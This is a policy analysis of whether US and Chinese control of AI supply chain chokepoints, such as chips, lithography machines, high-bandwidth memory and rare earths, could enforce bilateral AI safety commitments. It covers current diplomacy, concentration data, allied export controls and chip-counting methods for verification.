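# Can mutual supply chain dependence enforce international AI safety commitments?

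## The question and the background it needs

The supply chain behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs through several countries, and no government controls all of it. The United States and its partners hold the designs and the manufacturing tools for the best AI chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and many electronic parts, and it assembles much of the world's electronics. So each side needs things that the other can refuse to sell. Could the ability to withhold these supplies hold both sides to an agreement on AI safety?

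Suppose the United States and China have promised not to train any AI model above an agreed size until they have settled on safety tests for it. A year later, American intelligence notices that a data centre in western China is drawing far more electricity than its declared work requires, and a former engineer on the project confirms that a forbidden training run is under way. No court can make China stop, but the United States can stop licensing chips for Chinese buyers and press its allies to stop repairing the chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. The roles could also be reversed, with the secret run in Texas and China withholding rare earths from American manufacturers. In either case, the cheating government has to decide whether the model is worth the lost supplies, and the other has to decide whether to withhold them, since doing so costs it revenue, angers its own firms and invites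 retaliation.

A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that a buyer who loses them cannot replace them quickly. Two states are in *mutual dependence* when each controls a chokepoint that the other needs. A *cut-off* is the withholding of a good, service or licence from a state in response to its conduct. *Leverage* is the loss that a cut-off would impose on the target, relative to the sender's own loss. Leverage can therefore be small even when the target would lose a lot, if the sender would lose nearly as much.

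### What a state could promise

An *AI safety commitment* is a promise by a state to limit, pause, disclose or secure some kind of AI development or use. A limit on training is the easiest to put into numbers. Training a model takes *compute*, meaning the chips and data centres that do the calculations, and engineers can estimate how many arithmetical operations a training run involves. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A treaty could cap training runs at a set number of operations, or pause new runs above that number for a fixed period.

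Other promises concern information and conduct. Governments might promise to tell each other about serious accidents, or to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. They might agree to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can copy like any other file. They might also ban certain uses, such as letting software decide on its own to launch an attack.

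Supply chains matter much more for some of these promises than for others. A government needs chips in bulk to break a training limit, and it may depend on the other side for them. Letting software pick targets requires little that a customs officer would notice, so trade records would be unlikely to reveal that breach, though cutting off supplies could still punish it.

### Promises without a court or a police force

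Within a country, the victim of a broken contract can sue, and officers of the court can collect the debt, but no international body can enforce agreements between great powers in this way. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. A state that wants a judgment enforced must turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. When the court ruled against the United States in 1986 over its support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Council resolution that called for compliance. China dismissed an arbitral tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The World Trade Organization's dispute system went further than most, but instead of collecting penalties itself, it authorised the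 winning state to raise trade barriers against the loser.

That leaves states to enforce the commitments themselves. If one party to a bilateral treaty seriously breaches it, the law of treaties entitles the other to suspend or end it. This remedy works poorly when the treaty was meant to prevent a danger. If one side secretly trains a forbidden model, allowing the other to train one too restores fairness but may double the risk. Much of the appeal of a trade cut-off is that it lets the injured state respond to cheating without training the same kind of model.

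Mutual supply chain dependence can enforce a commitment only if someone detects violations. *Verification* is the gathering of evidence on whether a state keeps its commitment, while *enforcement* is whatever makes breaking the commitment worse for a state than keeping it. In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a violator who expects to be caught may still go ahead if the consequences are minor. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, ended in roughly that way. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and in 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian firms that it tied to the missile. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

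Evidence also has to come in time. A *breakout* is a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. The *response window* is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response no longer helps. That window has to be long enough for someone to discover the breakout, for governments to argue internally and with each other about what the evidence means and decide to act, and for the target to use up its stocks.

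### Seeing and denying

The standard account of how trade ties become instruments of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman argue that money, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs, because a newcomer to a network gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, has power over everyone who depends on it. Many earlier scholars had instead expected shared networks to restrain states, since each party to an exchange has something to lose.

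Farrell and Newman described two effects. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every cell, is the ability to see what passes through a network's hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to deny others access to the hub. SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment instructions, illustrates both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records and used them to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected a number of Iranian banks, and Iran had great trouble getting paid for its oil. A state can also have one effect without the other. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could watch a great deal of internet traffic but could not shut other states out in the same way.

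The theory needs some adjustment before it fits AI. Banks send messages through SWIFT every day, so anyone monitoring the service can keep monitoring it, and a bank that loses access is affected immediately. After delivering a chip, the seller may know who bought it but not what it computes, and a later cut-off stops new chips but leaves the old ones working. Rented computing is closer to the banking case because the owner of a data centre can close a customer's account the same day. Another difference is that Farrell and Newman wrote mostly about a state at the centre of a network on which others depend, whereas the United States and China control different hubs, and either can answer a cut-off with one of its own.

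### Coercion and the enforcement of a shared rule

Weaponized interdependence is a theory of how a state uses its position in an economic network to coerce others. A state enforcing a shared rule may use the same instruments, but the rule exists before the penalty, both sides have accepted it, and it binds the state imposing the penalty as well as the target. Most importantly, a state that keeps its commitments continues to receive supplies. If the United States would withhold a particular chip whatever China did about safety, then withholding it gives China no reason to comply.

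Recent practice has been coercive in this sense. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Beijing imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that a few days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the American technological lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither measure was a response to a broken AI safety commitment. This is a problem for any future agreement, because a cut-off imposed in the name of a shared rule would look much like these measures to the government it targeted.

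### Three jobs for mutual dependence

Mutual dependence could do three separate jobs for an AI agreement, and an arrangement that does one of them well may do another badly.

Supply chain dependence could reveal violations. Large training runs need a great deal of specialised equipment, and sellers, shippers and repair firms keep records of where it goes. An order that no declared project explains, or a shipment that never reaches its stated address, gives inspectors something to investigate. This requires no threats. But the records depend on continued trade, so a government that cuts off supply also loses some of its information about the other side.

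Mutual supply chain dependence could give countries a way to punish violations, such as building a secret data centre. This punishment is useful mainly as a deterrent. It deters a government from cheating only if that government believes that the other side will find out, that it will respond despite the economic cost to itself, and that the resulting loss will outweigh the benefits of the forbidden model. Tying trade to conduct on AI is a form of *linkage*, the practice of making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another.

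Supply chain dependence could also reward membership. Under *conditional supply*, a state gets access to a good only if it joins and obeys an agreement, so a state that stays outside goes without, and nobody has to prove that it broke a promise. Inspectors have less to do, but suppliers must all apply the same rule or the outsider will buy elsewhere. The outsider must also want the good. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Chinese orders for it had been scarce while China built up its own chip industry. A buyer that is learning to do without a product will not pay much or accept many obligations to keep access to it.

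### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Enforcement requires an agreement, and so far the two governments have agreed on little. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping decided at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first session shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and contrasts it with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. On the eve of the meetings, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

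The September summit nevertheless produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which each government can contact the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and they match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council wrote "AI", although the White House also said that the two sides had agreed on the new term. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would require using the channel or what notice each side would give.

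Bessent partly explained the purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that he warned against illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

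Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but conceded that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. According to *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (News Made Clear, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, Trump spoke of working on reasonable rules. Earlier, at the regional summit that had brought both leaders to Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

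Bessent is the source for the most definite promise to come out of Shenzhen. He told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account in Xiong includes Xi's general statement about human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a narrower principle in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the promise concerns decisions inside a chain of command, where a foreign supplier can see almost nothing.

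As of 5 December 2026, neither government has published terms for what would happen if the other broke a promise about AI, or publicly tied such a promise to trade. Yet the same leaders negotiate over both at the same meetings, and they expect to do so again in Miami in mid-December, with the trade truce also on the agenda. Bessent deliberately separated the two subjects, saying the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

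## What each side can withhold, and who controls it

A government can withhold only what the other side still buys. The loss also has to hurt before the response window closes, which depends on how quickly the target can find another supplier and how much it has stockpiled. By these tests, some famous chokepoints are weaker than they look, and several of the strongest are controlled by neither the United States nor China.

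Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put most steps of the AI supply chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It adds up the squares of the market shares s of all sellers and multiplies the sum by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with a single seller scores 10,000 and one with four equal sellers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and gallium 9,804, so the supply of machines, components and metals is much more concentrated than the supply of rented computing power.

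### From design software to finished servers

Three companies sell about 74% of the software engineers use to lay out chips. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but run from the United States. A customer that loses access can keep using its installed copies until the licences run out, but it gets no updates for new manufacturing processes.

Nvidia supplies about 86% of the world's AI chips, but it has little left to withhold from China. Its share of the Chinese market has fallen from 66% in 2024 to about zero, according to Tom's Hardware, partly because of American restrictions and partly because Beijing has steered buyers to domestic suppliers.

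Factories print a chip's circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and contains over 100,000 parts. The Netherlands has barred their export to China since 2019. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines and expose the most critical layers two to four times to get finer lines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produced 7-nanometre-class chips this way in 2022. Its next process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than the Taiwanese equivalent, and as few as one chip in five may work.

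ASML also accounts for 90% of immersion machine shipments, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a report by Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute. China already owns several hundred of these machines. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own engineers often do it on site. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to stop that service, along with sales of the more capable machines.

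Taiwan made about 92% of the most advanced processors, according to a 2021 estimate. The share is probably a little lower now that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has begun production in Arizona. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to get no further than the 5-nanometre class this decade, because Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are unlikely before 2030.

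An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is about two generations behind. Epoch AI identifies this memory as the tightest limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

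Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a common base, and TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced packaging. Huawei uses Chinese packaging firms and expects most of its performance gains up to 2028 to come from larger packages, which are harder to make and cost more when they fail.

China's strength in electronics assembly gives it less leverage over AI servers than over phones and laptops. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers. Assembly is among the easiest steps to move, and after the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 these companies moved much of their work for American customers out of mainland China, mainly to Taiwan and Mexico. They are now adding plants in Texas. China has a stronger position in server parts, including circuit boards, power supplies and the optical modules that link machines in a data centre. Losing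 these parts would delay American data centres, but other countries also make all of them.

### From ore to magnets

Rare earth deposits are fairly common, but processing them is difficult. The elements are so similar that refiners must pass them through long chains of chemical baths to separate them. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal, and the metal into alloys and magnets. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths, processes 90% and makes roughly 90% of the strongest magnets. It doesn't control the whole chain, though, since some of its heavy rare earth ore comes from Myanmar.

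Dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths that help magnets keep their strength when hot, are the hardest to replace. Since April 2025, China has required a licence for each export of these and five other elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) forecasts that new mines and refineries in Australia, Canada, Norway and elsewhere will substantially reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they open as planned, with heavy rare earths taking longest.

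Gallium, used in radar and power electronics, has no ore of its own. Refiners extract it while turning aluminium ore into alumina, and Chinese refiners produce about 99% of the world's primary supply. Germanium is used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. China refines perhaps 60% of it, and the prospects for replacing that supply are better, with possible production in Canada and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025). China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024. The ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), but sales to American military users remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

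A shortage of a metal that costs so little can still stop a factory. Akimitsu uses the standard result that, for small changes, a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by θ%, where θ is the input's share of the product's total cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10% rise in its price would add only 0.01% to that cost. But without any gallium, a manufacturer could not make that type of chip at any price. Trade figures in dollars therefore understate this dependence, and the effect of a price rise is a poor guide to the harm from a complete cut-off.

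The table brings the main figures together. The shares come mostly from Akimitsu, and those for magnets, germanium and server assembly are only approximate.

| Step | Main holder | Share | Time to replace | What delays the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, mainly American | 74% | Years for advanced chips | Installed copies and current licences |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US) | 86% | Huawei trails by three to four years | Installed chips run for years |
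| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Beyond 2030 | Nothing to run down: China has none |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 90% of shipments | Years; China is testing its own | Several hundred machines in China |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | 92% (2021 estimate) | Beyond 2030 | Stockpiled processors, nearly used up |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean firms and one American | About 100% | Beyond 2030 to match Nvidia's supply | Foreign stockpile, likely spent in 2026 |
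| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Years | Finished chips |
| AI server assembly | Taiwanese firms, in several countries | Most | Months to a year or two | Spare capacity outside China |
| Rare earth mining | China | 69% | Several years | Ore and oxide stocks |
| Rare earth processing | China | 90% | Early 2030s; heavy elements later | A few months to a year of stocks |
| Magnets | China | About 90% | Early 2030s | A few months to a year of stocks |
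| Gallium | China | 99% | Years | Stocks built up since 2023 |
| Germanium | China | About 60% | Shorter than for gallium | Stocks and re-exports |

### Goods that run out and goods that keep working

A cut-off stops a *flow*, which is an amount supplied per period, such as the chips delivered each month. How soon it does harm depends on the *stock*, which is the amount the buyer already holds, such as the chips installed in a data centre. A car factory uses up magnets with every car, so it stops when its supply runs out. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply, according to Camba, while the American defence stockpile would keep some weapons production going for several months. An AI chip keeps computing for years after delivery, so refusing to sell more only slows the growth of the buyer's stock.

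By that measure American firms are adding far more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, the totals are 23 million and 880,000, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output. Epoch's summary, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), rounds the gap to a factor of 25. An earlier estimate, in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, put Huawei at under 3% if it made one million chips in 2026, and at about 4% if it made two million. Neither comparison covers every American or Chinese firm (Google, for example, designs its own AI chips), but including the others would not close so wide a gap.

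Stockpiles have softened the effect of earlier restrictions. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million AI processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of American rules, and Fedasiuk and Torres believe that most of the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 came from this stockpile. Huawei has also relied on stockpiled memory. Epoch estimates that about 430,000 of its 2026 chips use foreign memory from earlier purchases and smuggling, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, which together make up a third of the year's output. Half uses a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity. Once the memory stockpile is gone, a cut-off should hurt more than it did in 2025, at least until CXMT expands.

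A halt to machine servicing works more slowly still. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at a conservative 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and it calculates that Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of them. Suppose ASML's engineers stop coming and SMIC loses 3% of its remaining capacity each month. The 3% is purely illustrative. After n months, capacity is

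60,000 × 0.97ⁿ

which gives about 41,600 wafers after one year, 28,900 after two and 20,000 after three. If SMIC put AI processors ahead of phone chips and everything else, Huawei would have enough wafers for three years. If the loss were 10% a month, that period would shrink to ten or eleven months. The true rate depends on how much maintenance Chinese engineers can do themselves and how many parts they have in store. And because memory is currently scarcer than processors, the first wafers lost might not reduce the number of finished AI chips at all.

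A forbidden training run using 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 35 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. That many chips is about 11% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A government that already had them in place could finish the run before a servicing cut-off made any difference. The cut-off would still limit what the government could do afterwards, including how many users it could serve and how soon it could train a larger successor.

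### One side's controls hit AI, the other's hit cars and weapons

The Carnegie Endowment places the two sides' chokepoints at opposite ends of the supply chain, so the industries a cut-off would hurt depend on which side imposes it.

Withholding memory or lithography from China reduces its ability to train and run AI models. This restricts the activity that the agreement would regulate, so it does some good even if it fails to change Beijing's mind. Withholding rare earths from the United States would harm American AI much less. Data centres use rare-earth magnets in fans and disk drives, and chipmaking machines need them too, but in amounts small enough for governments to reserve. Makers of cars, aircraft, missiles and industrial motors would lose the most. China would be relying on those industries to press the White House, and on the White House to press the AI company. China can target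 chips more narrowly. Its October 2025 rules, now suspended, provided for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for advanced chips, but the buyers would mostly have been in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

This doesn't make the Chinese threat weaker in every respect. An American president might care more about idle car factories in Michigan and Ohio than about a delay to a data centre. Carrying out the threat may also cost China little. Camba disputes that because the Chinese price of one rare earth oxide rose 40% in August 2025 after a shipment disruption, which raised costs for China's own magnet makers. But an export ban would normally leave more material in China and lower the price there, unless traders hoarded it. Chinese exporters would more predictably lose income, though that income is small compared with the value of the cars and weapons that need their magnets.

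The American side has a different problem, having already used much of its leverage. China cannot buy EUV machines or the best Nvidia chips, whatever it does about AI safety. It still gets mainly DUV machines, parts, servicing and design software from the United States and its allies, plus the offer of the second-tier H200 chip. That offer would be worth a lot if Beijing wanted it. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. But Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, so for now the chip works better as a possible reward than as something to take away.

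### Measuring power from trade tables

Economists have tried to measure this sort of power for whole economies. They start with an input-output table, which records how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) used a table of 80 economies with 50 industries each. They simulated a break in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries and compared each side's loss as a share of its own economic activity. The side with the smaller loss has power over the other, which is close to what leverage means here.

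Each simulation begins with the buyers. Let α be the share of a buyer's spending that goes to one type of input, and a the part of α that comes from the country on the other side of the break. Some trade leaks through, a fraction δ, and of the trade that stops, a fraction τ finds no replacement. The buyer is left with

α − τ(1 − δ)a

Suppose a car industry spends 30% of its input budget on electronics, and 12% of the budget goes to electronics from the sanctioning country. If a tenth of that trade continues despite the sanctions and firms replace half of the rest, the industry's electronics supply falls from 30% to 24.6% of the original input budget (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.246), a loss of 18%. Bhattathiripad and Veetil treat inputs as complements, so a factory short of electronics also needs less steel. They hold prices fixed, divide scarce goods among the remaining customers, and trace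 the losses from industry to industry until the figures stop changing.

Only about one in seven of the 3,160 relationships is close to balanced. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The United States is in the stronger position with all 79 of its partners, and China is in the stronger position with all of its partners except the United States. Most of the imbalance comes from size, because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy, and trade deficits explain almost none of it.

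These results show who could better bear a complete break in trade. They are less useful for a cut-off of selected goods, because fifty industries are far too few to isolate lithography or gallium. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) uses a related model and finds that, when one foreign industry at a time stops supplying India, losing Saudi and Emirati oil and gas does the most harm, followed by Australian coal and Chinese chemicals. No European industry reaches the top twenty. That ranking makes sense for India, which has little advanced chipmaking, but a Dutch machine builder would be easy to miss in such a table even for a country that could make no advanced chips without it. When whole countries stop supplying India, China has the largest effect, about twice that of the second-placed United Arab Emirates, because it sells India so many different things.

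### The suppliers in between

Much of the leverage that the United States has not yet used depends on the Dutch government, because the Dutch company ASML supplies most of the chipmaking machines and servicing that China still gets from abroad. Japan makes other chipmaking equipment and many of the wafers, and South Korea makes most of the memory. These three governments would not be parties to a bilateral AI safety agreement between the United States and China, but their companies would lose sales if Washington punished a breach.

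Washington can try to overrule them. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, an item made abroad needs an American export licence if it is the direct product of American technology or software. The rule could reach ASML's machines partly because they contain light sources from Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC later made processors for Huawei anyway, which shows how hard the rule is to enforce in a foreign factory.

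The three main equipment-producing countries, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, have also tried persuasion, and reportedly reached an informal understanding on chipmaking tools in January 2023. Fedasiuk and Torres complain that the Dutch took until September 2024 to extend their controls to the full range of advanced DUV and inspection tools, and that Chinese firms stockpiled in the meantime. In 2024 Chinese customers accounted for about 70% of ASML's DUV sales and more than a third of its total revenue.

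The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would use more pressure. It would cover both new immersion machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales would be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing its sovereignty and the harm to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). ASML's chief financial officer has warned that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). That prediction may be right, although ASML has an obvious interest in making it, since it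 expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, shows how such conflicts can spread. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred. Its European factories make the wafers, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that cuts the wafers and packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was blacklisted. The next day the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the loss of production and know-how to China, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended the chief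 executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Within weeks carmakers were warning of shutdowns, and Honda stopped a factory in Mexico.

At first, neither half of the company could do without the other, but this mutual dependence within a single firm did not produce a quick settlement. China began to allow exports again in November 2025 and the Dutch minister suspended the order, but by then the European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side started looking for local ones. A year later, Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion over an alleged rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and other defendants, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from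 Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials in charge of the company deny planning to split it, while Wingtech says they proposed doing so. The carmakers had no part in the original dispute.

Coalitions of suppliers had similar trouble during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and eventually Japan coordinated their bans on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal arrangement without a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how the lists of banned goods grew as American officials moved from restricting military products to restricting the know-how behind them. Longer lists were harder to enforce and cost allied firms more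 business, which gave them more reason to cheat. In 1987, after analysts noticed unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Washington's attempts to punish foreign companies under American law caused political crises with its allies.

CoCom had some success. An American defence official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years, although the CIA soon found the Soviets catching up faster than expected. Conditions are less favourable now. America's allies trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union, and many feel less threatened by it. Chinese firms are also much better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they get.

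To enforce an AI safety commitment, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to stop sales to China at short notice if it broke a promise to the United States, and resume them once it complied. CoCom did not require this of its members, who shared an adversary and argued mainly about which goods to ban. The three allies would want evidence of the violation before giving up the business.

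## What the supply chain can reveal about compliance

Much of that evidence would come from records that suppliers keep for business reasons. ASML knows where it delivered its machines, the memory makers know how many stacks they have shipped, and Nvidia knows whom it has invoiced. A government that could combine these records would have a fair idea of how many AI chips exist and where most of them went.

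### The records a chip leaves behind

Lithography machines are so complicated that buyers need the manufacturer's engineers to install them. When those engineers return for maintenance, they can see whether a machine is still in place and roughly how heavily the factory uses it. States could probably prevent secret chip production for years by tracking such machines, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 review by Scher and Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Fedasiuk and Torres favour halting servicing as a penalty, but that would also end the visits and leave ASML knowing less about Chinese factories.

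A chip factory's basic production record is its number of *wafer starts*, the silicon wafers on which it begins work. Multiplying wafer starts by the number of chips on each wafer and by the *yield*, the share of chips that work, gives the factory's output. But manufacturers keep their yields confidential, and the same production line may also make phone processors, so wafer starts give only an upper limit on AI chip production.

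Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory narrow the estimate of how many AI processors are being made, because few other products use it and engineers know how many stacks each chip model needs. The packaging plant's records give a nearly direct count of finished chips. Each chip also carries a unique identifier. Some, including Nvidia's H100, hold a secret cryptographic key that could be used to verify the chip's identity remotely, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would withstand an attack by a determined government.

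Once a chip leaves the factory, the evidence consists of invoices, customs forms and delivery addresses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for surges in chip imports that a region's declared data centres cannot explain. Records are much sparser after the first sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Burga) notes that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after export. To fill this gap, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that companies notify the department of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

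At the end of the chain, the data centre needs a power connection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 120 megawatts, which would be hard for a utility to overlook. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips each would be much easier to miss, since about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

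### Counting chips with a margin of error

Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium that a plant should hold with what they find there, and call the difference *material unaccounted for*. The same balance works for chips:

missing = produced or imported − exported or scrapped − found

Suppose a country's chip companies received 2.1 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a year, and each chip uses six. If the packaging plants spoiled or stored about 60,000 stacks, the rest were enough for 340,000 chips. Inspectors can't be sure of the plants' losses, so they attach a margin of error of 10,000 chips to the 340,000 estimate. The country can document that it scrapped 5,000 chips, and inspectors find 325,000 in its data centres, give or take 3,000. That leaves 10,000 missing.

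These margins are standard errors, which means that the true number lies within one margin of the estimate about two times in three. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

√(10,000² + 3,000²) ≈ 10,400

The inspectors can therefore report 10,000 missing chips, give or take 10,400. Perhaps no chips are missing and the plants spoiled more memory than they thought, but the inspectors also can't rule out that 30,000 are missing. Suppose the packaging plants hand over the serial number of every finished chip, which cuts the margin on production from 10,000 to 1,000. The combined margin then drops to about 3,200. A gap of 10,000 is now more than three times the margin, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times, so the government would need to explain it.

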